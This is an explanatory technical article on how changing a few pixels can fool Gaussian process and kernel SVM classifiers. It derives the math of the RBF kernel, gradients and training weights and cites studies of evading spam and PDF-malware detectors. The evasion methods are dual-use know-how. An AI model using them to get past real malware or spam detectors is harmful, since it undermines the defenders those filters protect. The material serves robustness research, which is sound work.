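# How a few changed pixels can fool Gaussian process and kernel classifiers

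## Kernel classifiers and attacks that change a few pixels

A kernel classifier labels an input by measuring its similarity to labelled examples. Given an image of a handwritten digit, it compares the image with its stored training images and adds up their contributions, giving more weight to the similar ones. In a two-class problem, the sign of the total decides the class. The best-known kernel classifiers are the support vector machine (SVM) and the Gaussian process classifier, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

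A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel. Much of the research on this topic uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. Dividing the stored grey levels by 255 puts every number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and changing one pixel moves the point along one dimension. The attacks described here change only a handful of pixels to make the classifier give the wrong label.

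Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace attacks on trained classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. The idea then spread that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a kernel SVM for detecting malicious PDFs worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, but they had in effect designed the attack for linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, instead followed the slope of the classifier's own score and evaded both kernel SVMs and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues made "adversarial examples" famous in 2014 by fooling deep image-recognition networks. That November, *Notes on "Intriguing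 Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a university reading group, still suggested trying the same on an SVM.

### The kernel and the score

A kernel is a function that takes two images and returns their similarity as a number. Gaussian process classifiers most often use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The squared distance ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in two images. Identical images have similarity v, the kernel's variance, and the similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows. The lengthscale l sets how fast it falls. If two images differ only in ten pixels, which are black in one and white in the other, their squared distance is 10. With v = 1, their similarity is 0.95 at a lengthscale of 10, 0.29 at a lengthscale of 2, and 0.007 at a lengthscale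 of 1.

The Gaussian kernel is also called the squared exponential or exponentiated quadratic (EQ) kernel. SVM papers usually write γ for 1/(2l²), so a large γ means a short lengthscale. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) write in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* that a long lengthscale gives the classifier a flat decision surface, a short one gives it a curved, local surface, and the designer can set the lengthscale before training.

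The classifier turns similarities into a score:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ. Each has a weight αᵢ, which is positive if the image moves the score towards class +1 and negative if towards class −1. A training image far from x adds almost nothing to the score, whatever its weight. If x is far from all of them, the score is close to zero.

This formula covers any method that minimises a loss on the training data plus a penalty on the complexity of the function. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) derive it from the representer theorem in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. The methods differ in the loss they use, and therefore in their weights. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the true label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero once an image is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Training images past that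 point get a weight of zero, so the SVM's sum runs over only some of the training images, the support vectors. SVM papers also write the signed weight as αᵢyᵢ, a positive number times a label, and add a constant b to the score.

A Gaussian process generally gives every training image some weight, but it is closely related to the SVM. *Bayesian Nonlinear Support Vector Machines for Big Data* (2017) describes a model that puts a Gaussian process prior on the SVM's decision function. An attacker changes the input x, which enters the formula only through the kernel. Once the weights are known, the same calculation therefore gives the effect of a changed pixel for an SVM and a Gaussian process with the same kernel.

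### How a Gaussian process reaches a probability

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, use one as a prior for the unknown score function before looking at any labels. Under this prior, the scores of any finite set of images are jointly normal, with mean zero and covariances given by the kernel. Two images that are similar according to the kernel will probably have similar scores. The score function is "latent", meaning unobserved, because the training data contain only labels.

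A link function connects the latent score to the labels. The usual choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−f), which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50%, a score of 3 into about 95% and a score of −3 into about 5%. To make a prediction, Ebden (2008), in *Gaussian Processes for Classification*, first evaluates the latent function and then squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the cumulative normal curve, though any S-shaped curve will work.

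Learning means updating the prior on the labels. If the labels were real-valued measurements with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the weights would be α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities among the training images. Labels of +1 and −1 do not have normal noise, so the exact calculation has no closed form. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable scores for the training images given their labels, f̂, and then replaces the true posterior distribution with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. This leaves a regression problem with f̂ in place of the labels. The weights are α = K⁻¹f̂, and the posterior mean of the latent function is the score f(x) from the formula above.

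The posterior variance measures how uncertain the model is about the score. It equals the kernel's variance v minus the reduction due to the training images, so it is small near those images and rises to v far away from them. To get the class probability, the classifier averages the link function over this uncertainty, which pulls the probability towards 50%. A score of 3 gives 95% if the variance is zero, but only about 87% if the variance is 4.

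The averaging pulls the probability towards 50% but never past it, so a positive score gives a probability above 50% however large the variance. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, use this fact to justify attacks that follow the posterior mean alone. It also helps a defender who wants a guarantee, because a limit on how far the score can move still holds when the classifier takes the variance into account. Whether an altered image raises the variance enough to expose the attack has to be tested by experiment.

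### Few pixels or all of them

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The L0 count is the number of pixels that differ, the L2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. A sparse perturbation is a change with a small L0 count. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines it as a change to at most k pixels, each of which may take any permitted value.

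These measures can rank the same edits in opposite orders. Turning one black pixel white has an L0 count of 1, an L2 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Brightening all 784 pixels by 8/255, a shift that is hard to see, has an L0 count of 784, an L2 size of 0.88 and an L∞ size of about 0.03. The two edits are nearly equal in L2 size, but the single-pixel edit is about thirty times larger in L∞ size and 784 times smaller in L0 count. The two kinds of edit also look different. Biggio and Roli liken small changes in every pixel to a blur, and large changes in a few pixels to salt-and-pepper noise.

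So we can learn little about one kind of limit from evidence about another. Yadav and colleagues found kernel classifiers consistently more robust than neural networks without adversarial training, by as much as 40 percentage points in multiclass tasks and 70 in two-class tasks. But they limited the attacker by L∞ and L2, and their numbers do not show how many pixels an attacker would need to change.

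The right measure depends on what one wants to protect. Grosse, Smith and Backes recommend the L0 count for binary data, such as the presence or absence of features in a malware file, but prefer L2 or L∞ for images, because a good attack image should look unchanged. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, argue that the choice should also depend on how much of the input the attacker controls. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change only part of the picture, but can change that part however they like. Someone trying to get past a spam filter may control only some of its input features, and Biggio and colleagues likewise suppose that a spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. In such cases the attacker is limited by the number of inputs they can change, and the changes don't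 need to be invisible.

The sticker is an imperfect example because it covers a connected patch, which can be a lot of pixels in a detailed photograph, whereas an attacker limited only by the L0 count can change single pixels anywhere in the image. For the same number of pixels, that attacker is stronger than one with a sticker. Assuming the stronger attacker is reasonable when testing a defence, but it can make a physical attack look easier than it is.

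### What the attacker knows

Smith and colleagues assume that the classifier's owner trained it on trustworthy data and that the attacker changes only the image to be classified, after training. Every altered pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker may know everything, including the training data, the algorithm and the exact image. This is called a white-box attack. A gray-box attacker knows the type of classifier but not its trained parameters, and a black-box attacker can use only the classifier's answers. With a kernel classifier, full knowledge includes the training images themselves, because they are needed to compute the score. In a two-class problem, the attacker has no target class to choose because there is only one wrong answer.

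Smith and colleagues grant that real attackers will usually have less access than this. The assumption gives a worst case, which a security assessment needs, and attacks with less access can work almost as well. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, an attacker without access to the trained model collected 100 files, labelled them by querying the target, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real classifier almost as often as those made with full knowledge of it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) likewise reports reliable evasion of SVMs through a substitute, so on this evidence keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

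### What counts as a successful attack

The simplest criterion for a successful attack is that the predicted class changes, so that the probability crosses 50%. This is a weak test because an image that starts at 51% needs only a small change. Biggio and colleagues also point out that a defender can stop an attack that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Smith and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a traffic light. A car that is 55% confident the light is green should stop anyway. The dangerous case is when an attack takes the car from 99% confident of red to 99% confident of green. They call this change from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one a confident misclassification.

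If robustness is measured between fixed confidence levels, say 5% and 95%, a designer can make a classifier look safe by making its predictions less confident. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on complexity during training, does this by shrinking all the scores. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a logistic regression on two inputs. With light regularisation, changing one input is enough to get from 5% to 95%. With more, the attacker has to change both, and with more still, no change to the inputs is enough. The last classifier would count as perfectly robust only because it never makes a confident prediction.

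To solve this, they compute the classifier's score for every training image, take the 5th and 95th percentiles as thresholds, and ask how many pixels an attacker must change to move the score from one to the other. If regularisation halves all the scores, it also halves the gap between the thresholds.

The correction matters in practice. In one task, telling zeros from ones, the gap between the two thresholds is 12.5 at a lengthscale of about 2 and only 2.5 at a lengthscale of about 46. If the thresholds lie at equal distances from zero, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 99.8% in the first case, and 22% and 78% in the second (ignoring the variance). The second classifier is more accurate (99% against 90.5%), but under a fixed 95% rule hardly any of its training images would count as confidently classified, and it would appear almost impossible to attack.

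The percentile rule is a heuristic, as Smith and colleagues say, and it depends on the mix of classes. With equal numbers of each class, the most extreme 5% of all training images are the most extreme 10% of their own class, so the test is demanding. If one class made up less than 5% of the data, one of the thresholds would normally fall among images of the other class, and the measure would lose its meaning. The criterion for success also matters when comparing results. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues needed to change an average of 2.76 pixels to get threes classified as eights or the reverse, and 1.47 for ones and nines, but they counted an attack as successful once the prediction crossed 50%. A confident misclassification of the same images could take more changes.

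### The digit tasks

MNIST has ten classes, but most of the experiments on Gaussian processes use two at a time. This suits the score formula, where the sign of the score decides the class. It also keeps the computation manageable, because exact Gaussian process methods invert a matrix with one row and one column for every training image, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of images.

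| Task | Pixels the classifier uses | Accuracy of the Gaussian process | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | 784 (28 × 28) | 94.4% | Grosse and colleagues, *How Wrong Am I?* |
| 1 or 9 | 784 (28 × 28) | 99.6% | Grosse and colleagues, *How Wrong Am I?* |
| 3 or 5 | 43, from an 8 × 8 version | over 80%, with 100 training images | Smith and colleagues |
| 0 or 1 | 475, from the 28 × 28 version | 90.5% to 100%, depending on the lengthscale | Smith and colleagues |

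An SVM with an RBF kernel does about as well on the tasks where Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues tried both, with 97.4% for threes and eights and 99.6% for ones and nines. Biggio and colleagues had earlier turned a 3 into a 7, but they used a linear SVM and limited the total change in grey level, so there is no pixel count to compare.

The number of pixels in use affects how to interpret a result. Three changed pixels are 7% of the image in the reduced task with threes and fives, but only 0.6% in the task with zeros and ones. An attacker also gains nothing by changing the pixels that Smith and colleagues left out, since the classifier doesn't use them.

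## How far one pixel can move the classifier's score

The RBF kernel compares two images through their squared distance, and each pixel adds one term to that distance. The effect of changing a single pixel therefore has an exact formula. Suppose pixel j has the value x_j in the image under attack and x_ij in the training image xᵢ. Adding δ to the pixel changes the squared distance between the two images by 2δ(x_j − x_ij) + δ², whatever the other pixels are. The kernel puts this distance in an exponent, so the change multiplies the similarity by

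exp(−[2δ(x_j − x_ij) + δ²] / 2l²)

Smith and colleagues use the same property, that the kernel factorises across the inputs, in their proof of a minimum number of pixels. They note that most other kernels based on the distance between two images don't have this property. With the exponential kernel, v·exp(−‖x − x′‖/l), a pixel's effect also depends on how far apart the images are in all the other pixels.

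### Switching a pixel from black to white

For a black pixel that turns white, x_j is 0 and δ is 1. The change brings the image closer to training images with ink at that pixel (a value of 1) and multiplies its similarity to them by g = exp(1/(2l²)). It also takes the image further from training images without ink there (a value of 0) and divides its similarity to them by g. Similarity to a training image with a mid-grey of 0.5 at the pixel stays the same. Turning a white pixel black has the opposite effect on the images with and without ink.

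| Lengthscale l | Factor for images with ink at the pixel | Factor for images without | Ratio of the two, exp(1/l²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

Classifiers at both ends of this table can be accurate. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse and colleagues separated ones from nines with an accuracy of 98.3% at a lengthscale of 1 and 99.5% at a lengthscale of 8. The table shows only how the similarities change. The effect on the score also depends on the weights, so the second classifier isn't necessarily far harder to attack.

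To find that effect, split the score into two parts. Let S₁ be the sum of αᵢk(x, xᵢ) over the training images with ink at the pixel, and S₀ the sum over those without. Before the switch the score is S₁ + S₀, and afterwards it is

g·S₁ + S₀/g

(This treats every training pixel as fully black or fully white.)

Suppose two images both have a score of 1, and the lengthscale is 2. In the first, S₁ is 0.2 and S₀ is 0.8, and switching one pixel lowers the score only to 0.93. In the second, S₁ is −4 and S₀ is 5. The switch changes them to −4.53 and 4.41, so the score falls to −0.12 and the class changes. The second image's score was a small difference between two large sums, so a 13% increase in the size of the negative sum and a 12% decrease in the positive one were enough to change its sign.

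If no training image has ink at a pixel, S₁ is zero, and turning the pixel white divides the whole score by g. The score gets closer to zero but keeps its sign, so the class stays the same however many such pixels the attacker switches. An SVM is different because its score includes a constant b, which does not shrink. Switching these pixels moves the score towards b, and the class can flip if b and the original score have opposite signs.

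### The gradient of the score

Many attacks don't calculate the effect of a full switch. They use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when a pixel begins to change:

∂f/∂x_j = (1/l²) Σ αᵢ (x_ij − x_j) k(x, xᵢ)

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse and colleagues use the chain rule to derive how the classifier's score changes with one pixel. The score changes with the image's similarity to training image xᵢ at the rate αᵢ, and that similarity changes with pixel j at the rate (x_ij − x_j)k(x, xᵢ)/l². Moving a pixel towards its value in a positively weighted training image therefore raises that image's contribution to the score, and nearby training images have the most influence.

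The gradient can also explain a prediction. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) uses the gradient of a Gaussian process classifier's probability to show which inputs matter for a particular example. In its demonstration with two inputs, the gradient is longest at the transition between the classes, but some gradients near the edges of the plot point away from the positive class.

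A more basic problem is that the gradient can ignore training images that matter when a pixel is fully switched. If the pixel is black, x_ij − x_j is zero for every training image that is also black there, so the gradient is S₁/l² and does not depend on S₀. But a full switch makes all those images less similar to the input, and the resulting change in the score can outweigh the change from the images with ink.

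Suppose that S₁ is 1, S₀ is 2 and the lengthscale is 1. As the pixel brightens, the score rises from 3 to 3.22 at a grey level of about 0.44, then falls to 2.86 when the pixel is fully white. The score starts at 3 and the gradient there is 1, so a straight-line prediction for a white pixel is 4. An attacker who turned the pixel fully white to raise the score would lower it instead.

A longer lengthscale does not remove the problem. With the same sums and a lengthscale of 4, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.06, but the score falls by 0.03. When the lengthscale is long, the true effect of a full switch is roughly the gradient's prediction minus f(x)/(2l²). The extra term comes from the δ² in the one-pixel formula, which lowers every similarity by the same factor, pulling the score towards zero. The gradient therefore predicts the change well near the class boundary, where f(x) is small, but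 it can predict a change in the wrong direction far from the boundary.

The pull towards zero helps an attacker at first, because it weakens a confident prediction of the right class. Once the score has crossed zero, the pull makes a confident misclassification harder to achieve. Smith and colleagues had this problem when they adapted an attack designed for neural networks, which finds the pixels with the largest gradients and sets them to their extreme values. Against a Gaussian process, this often moved the image away from all the training data, and the score went back to near zero. They still used the gradient to choose the pixel, but then searched its range of values for the one that changed the score most.

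*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* similarly warns that when inputs can change only in whole steps, a step along the gradient may be so large that it makes the attack worse, and the attacker should discard such steps. For neural networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls the gradient's sign the most reliable first-order information about a single pixel, and its attack uses the sign to choose between the pixel's two extreme values. The sign is less dependable with an RBF kernel, as the example above shows, but an attacker who knows the weights can check it with little computation by putting the full switch into the exact formula.

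### When the gradient leads nowhere

The lengthscale can also change the gradient's sign. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) shows this with two stored points, one from each class. If a pixel is black in the test image, white in the stored image of the target class and mid-grey in the stored image of the source class, brightening it brings the test image closer to both. With weights of equal size and squared distances of 10 to the target image and 2 to the source image, the gradient favours brightening the pixel only when the lengthscale is above 2.4. Below that, the nearby source image has the larger effect on the gradient.

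A short lengthscale also leaves flat regions between the training images, where the similarities and the gradient are all close to zero. At a lengthscale of 1, an image at a squared distance of 50 has a similarity of about 10⁻¹¹. Han and Rubinstein trained two SVMs on a toy problem with two inputs, and both classified the test data perfectly. Gradient descent from two starting points crossed the boundary of the smoother SVM. With the other SVM, whose lengthscale was ten times shorter, the same points moved away from the boundary or took many more steps to reach it. Following the gradient made them less similar to their own class without making them more similar to the other.

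The same thing happened with MNIST digits. When Han and Rubinstein tried to turn threes into fours, gradient descent succeeded every time at a lengthscale of about 7, 53.4% of the time at about 3.2, 14.8% at 2 and 5.3% at 1. The SVMs' accuracy stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%. These attacks could change every pixel, so the figures don't show how many pixels an attack needs to change.

They are also weak evidence that a short lengthscale makes a classifier safe. In the ten-class version, gradient descent fooled an SVM with a lengthscale of 1 only about 24% of the time. Han and Rubinstein then followed the gradient of the ratio between the current class's score and the runner-up's, and succeeded every time. Most of the apparent robustness had come from a poor search method. They could not repeat this test with two classes, because the two scores are then equal and opposite, so their ratio never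 changes.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues checked for it by attacking their classifiers with a method that uses only the outputs, and found no sign of it in ordinary kernel machines. They too found that shorter lengthscales generally gave more robustness. But their attacks made small changes to many pixels, and the gradient is much more accurate for a small change than for a full switch. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) avoids the problem by calculating guaranteed limits on the prediction, and compares these limits with estimates from gradient-based attacks, including cases where the attacks fail.

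### A worked example with two images

A classifier with only two stored images can show how many pixels an attacker needs to change. The images differ in ten pixels, each black in one image and white in the other. The target-class image has weight a and the source-class image has weight −b, so a positive score means the target class. The test image starts as a copy of the source image, and the attacker changes its pixels one at a time to match the target image.

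After m changes, the squared distance is m to the source image and 10 − m to the target image. With v = 1, the score is

f = a·exp(−(10 − m)/2l²) − b·exp(−m/2l²)

The score is positive when the first term is larger than the second. Taking logarithms of both terms and rearranging gives

m > 5 − l² ln(a/b)

If the weights are equal, the logarithm is zero and the attacker needs six pixels at any lengthscale. The classifier then assigns the label of the nearer image, so the attacker has to move more than halfway to the target image. If the target image has twice the weight, five pixels are enough at a lengthscale of 1, and three at a lengthscale of 2. At a lengthscale of 2, the score starts at −0.43 and rises to −0.23 after one pixel, −0.04 after two and 0.15 after three.

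| Weight ratio a/b | Pixels needed at l = 1 | At l = 2 | At l = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 (already misclassified) |

The lengthscale makes no difference in the row with equal weights because its two effects cancel. The ratio of the target's contribution to the source's starts at (a/b)·exp(−5/l²), and each changed pixel multiplies it by exp(1/l²), the last column of the earlier table. A longer lengthscale therefore weakens each pixel's effect and reduces the source image's initial advantage by the same proportion.

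The advantage from unequal weights, however, grows with the square of the lengthscale and equals l² ln(a/b) pixels. If the target image has twice the weight, the attacker needs to change 0.7 fewer pixels at a lengthscale of 1 and 2.8 fewer at a lengthscale of 2. If the source image has the larger weight, a long lengthscale helps the defender instead, as the first row shows.

The RBF kernel does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. A few changes are enough when the weights favour the target class and the lengthscale is long enough for those weights to matter, or when the image starts near the decision boundary. In the case that otherwise takes three changes, an image that already matched the target in two of the ten pixels would need only one.

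I set these weights by hand. In a real classifier they come from training, where correlated pixels and similar training images can make them very unequal. But they can only be so unequal if the classifier is to classify its own training images correctly. With a weight ratio of 2, for example, a lengthscale above about 2.7 would put the unaltered source image in the wrong class.

In the example, a confident misclassification also takes more changed pixels than a bare change of class. With a ratio of 2 and a lengthscale of 2, changing three pixels changes the class, but moving the score from −0.43 to +0.43 takes five. With equal weights, the attacker would have to change all ten to move the score that far.

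### Comparison with a linear classifier

A linear classifier has one weight w_j for each pixel, and its score is the sum of w_j x_j plus a constant. Turning pixel j from black to white adds w_j to the score of any image, whatever the values of the other pixels. Half the change has half the effect, so an attacker always does best by making a changed pixel fully black or fully white. Smith and colleagues note that, for logistic regression, one can find the number of changes needed by sorting the weights by size and adding them up until the total covers the required change in score.

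An attack on a linear classifier therefore follows the same order for every input. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* reports experiments on malicious PDF files in which the attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear SVM, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized", until that keyword's count reached the permitted maximum, and then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade detection. The SVM with an RBF kernel was harder to evade.

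With an RBF kernel, the best pixel to change depends on the image, because S₁ and S₀ depend on which training images are nearby. Turning a pixel white could push one handwritten 3 towards being classified as an 8, if the 8s most like it have a stroke there. The same change could push a different 3 further into the correct class, if the training 3s most like it have a stroke there.

The most that changing one input can move the score is harder to find for a Gaussian process than for a linear classifier. For a linear classifier with inputs between 0 and 1, it is the largest absolute weight. For a Gaussian process, finding it requires considering every possible image. Smith and colleagues tried this on an artificial problem with eight inputs and 50 training points in three clusters, where logistic regression did no better than chance and the Gaussian process was 96% accurate. The gap between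 their two confidence thresholds was 0.321. A brute-force search found a single-input change that moved the score by 0.144, or 45% of the gap. They also proved that no single-input change could move it by more than 0.220, or 69% of the gap, so an attacker would need to change at least two of the eight inputs to cause a confident misclassification.

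## How correlated pixels and similar training images shape the weak points

How far one pixel can move the score depends on the weights of the training images and on which of those images have ink at that pixel. Two features of the training data affect both: neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, and many images are nearly alike.

### Lone dots and longer strokes

A pen stroke in a handwritten digit is usually several pixels wide, so most pixels have nearly the same value as the pixels next to them. The RBF kernel does not use this correlation. Fully switching one pixel changes the image by a squared distance of 1 wherever the pixel is, so lengthening a stroke by one pixel changes it by the same distance as adding a white dot in an empty corner.

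Shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way would make the digits unreadable, but it wouldn't change the distances between images or the classifier's predictions.

Williams and Barber give the kernel a separate lengthscale for each input, so training can make it less sensitive to irrelevant ones. A dot in the corner can then have less effect than a dot in the middle, but a dot's effect still doesn't depend on its neighbours. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, argue more generally that simple kernels such as the RBF represent images too poorly to match deep neural networks.

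The Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account. Its square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the change to the image and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of the pixels' variances and covariances. Take two pixels that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both by 1 gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, and brightening only one gives 5.3, because the data rarely vary that way. The RBF kernel's squared distances are 2 and 1, so it ranks the two edits in the opposite order, as does the L0 count. An attacker limited to changing a few pixels can therefore easily make edits that look nothing like natural variation.

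### Two correlated pixels in a linear classifier

A classifier trained on correlated pixels can also come to rely on the differences between them. A linear classifier with two pixels is enough to show this. If the pixel values in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two class means. Let d = (1, 0.5), so that images of class +1 are on average brighter by one standard deviation in the first pixel and by half a standard deviation in the second. The gap between the scores of the two class means is then w·d, which is a natural unit for measuring an attack.

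| Correlation | Weights | Effect of brightening the first pixel by 1 | Effect of brightening both by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 gaps | 1.20 gaps |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1.00 gaps | 1.00 gaps |
| 0.9 | (2.9, −2.1) | 1.57 gaps | 0.43 gaps |
| 0.99 | (25.4, −24.6) | 1.94 gaps | 0.06 gaps |

At a correlation of 0.9, the second pixel has a negative weight even though class +1 is brighter there. A thick pen, for example, might brighten both pixels in images of either class, and subtracting the second pixel from the first removes most of this shared variation. The difference between the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.45, compared with 1.41 for uncorrelated pixels, so even a small difference is informative and the classifier gives it a large weight. An attacker who brightens one pixel and leaves its neighbour alone creates a difference of 1, more than twice the usual spread.

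This reliance makes the classifier more accurate on natural images. With equal numbers of each class, the weights (2.9, −2.1) classify 75% of the correlated data correctly, compared with 67% for the weights (1, 0.5), which don't account for the correlation. Using the second set would halve the effect of a one-pixel attack but make the classifier more sensitive to changes in both pixels together.

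The figures are for a change of one standard deviation. A pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it from black to white changes it by at least two standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.9, the switch moves the score by at least 3.1 gaps.

The weakness arises only if the difference between the correlated pixels also carries information about the class. If both pixels were brighter by the same amount in class +1, so that d = (1, 1), the two weights would be equal, and a unit change in one pixel would move the score by half a gap, whatever the correlation. The two-pixel example shows how the weakness can arise, but the weakness could be quite different in size in a digit classifier, where each pixel has many correlated neighbours.

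### When an RBF classifier is almost linear

The two-pixel calculation carries over to an RBF classifier if its lengthscale is long compared with the distances between images. The exponential in the kernel is then close to a straight line:

k(x, xᵢ) ≈ v(1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2l²)

For two images at a squared distance of 50, with v = 1 and a lengthscale of 20, the exact similarity is 0.939 and the straight-line approximation is 0.938. At a lengthscale of 8, the values are 0.68 and 0.61 respectively. At a lengthscale of 2, the approximation is useless, giving −5.25.

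Putting the approximation into the score formula and expanding the square leaves a constant, a term that is linear in the pixels, and the term −v‖x‖²Σαᵢ/2l². The last term vanishes if the weights of the training images add up to zero. Training a standard SVM with a constant b forces them to do so, and in a Gaussian process with a long lengthscale and balanced classes they nearly do. What remains is a linear classifier in which pixel j has the weight

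w_j = (v/l²) Σ αᵢ x_ij

A long lengthscale isn't quite enough to guarantee this. If a Gaussian process fits the labels with almost no noise, its weights can be very large and have opposite signs. The linear parts of the weighted kernel terms then cancel, leaving the small curved remainder, which the large weights magnify. The noise variance σ² prevents this by penalizing such large weights.

The noise also damps the reliance on differences between pixels. Suppose the weights come from regression on the labels, α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, include this among their approximations as a heuristic that ignores the fact that labels are discrete. In the near-linear case with balanced classes, the pixel weights are then proportional to

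(Σ + λI)⁻¹d, with λ = σ²l²/(vn)

where n is the number of training images. The λ adds the same amount to the variance of every pattern of change. With a correlation of 0.9, changes in which the two pixels move together have a variance of 1.9, and changes in which they move apart have a variance of 0.1. A λ of 0.1 doubles the smaller variance, which halves the weight that the classifier gives to the difference. It increases the larger variance by only 5%.

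| λ, relative to the variance of a pixel | Effect of brightening the first pixel by 1 | Accuracy on the correlated data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 gaps | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.37 gaps | 74.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 gaps | 70.2% |
| 1 | 0.97 gaps | 68.7% |

The first bit of damping costs little accuracy, but getting the effect down to one gap costs about six percentage points.

The formula for λ also shows that damping weakens as the training set grows. With a lengthscale of 20, v = 1, σ² = 0.1 and pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5, λ is half the variance of a pixel for 320 training images and a tenth of it for 1,600. More data give the classifier better evidence that the small differences are informative, so it relies on them more. A longer lengthscale strengthens the damping, since λ grows with the square of the lengthscale.

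### How large the weights can get

In regression on the labels, each training image's weight depends on all the others through the inverse of the similarity matrix. Two identical images with the same label each get about half the weight one would get alone. In more complicated groups, some images can get weights with the opposite sign from their labels.

Suppose a training set contains an image labelled +1 and three variants, also labelled +1, each with a different pixel switched. At a lengthscale of 2, the original has a similarity of 0.88 to each variant, and the variants have a similarity of 0.78 to one another. Regression without noise gives each variant a weight of 0.53. Together the variants would raise the original's score to 1.41, so the original gets a weight of −0.41 to bring the score back to 1. This negative weight also pulls the scores of nearby images towards the other class.

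Classification with the Laplace approximation cannot produce such a weight. Bortolussi (2015), in *Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the derivation from the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006). At the most probable scores f̂, the weight of each training image equals the slope of the log probability of its label. For the logistic link this is

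αᵢ = tᵢ − πᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1, and πᵢ is the probability of class +1 at the score f̂ᵢ. The weight is always between 0 and 1 for an image of class +1, and between −1 and 0 for an image of class −1. If the fitted score gives an image of class +1 a probability of 99%, the image gets a weight of only 0.01. If it gives 10%, the weight is 0.9.

The link function determines whether the weights have a limit. With the cumulative normal curve, the weights also keep the sign of the label, but they grow with the error and have no fixed maximum. A training image with a score of 3 on the wrong side gets a weight of about 3.3 in absolute value.

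The SVM's weights also have the same signs as the labels, and their maximum size is C, the penalty for training errors, which the designer sets. In *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*, Sollich (2002) divides the support vectors into marginal and hard images. Marginal images score exactly 1 on the correct side and have weights between 0 and C, while hard images score lower and have the full weight C.

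If there is noise, regression weights also have a limit of √n/σ² in absolute value. But with 500 training images and a σ² of 0.1, that limit is 224. The next table compares the methods on the group of four images and on a second training set of only two images, which differ in one pixel and belong to opposite classes. Both sets use v = 1 and a lengthscale of 2.

| How training sets the weights | Original image in the group of four | Each of its variants | Opposite-class pair |
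|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, no noise | −0.41 | 0.53 | ±8.5 |
| Regression, σ² = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | ±4.6 |
| Laplace approximation, logistic link | 0.27 | 0.28 | ±0.49 |

A moderate amount of noise removes the negative weight in the group of four. The opposite-class pair is a bigger problem. Its two images are almost equally similar to any input, so their contributions nearly cancel unless the weights are large. Regression without noise makes the weights large enough to give the images scores of +1 and −1, so changing the single pixel that separates them changes the score by 2.

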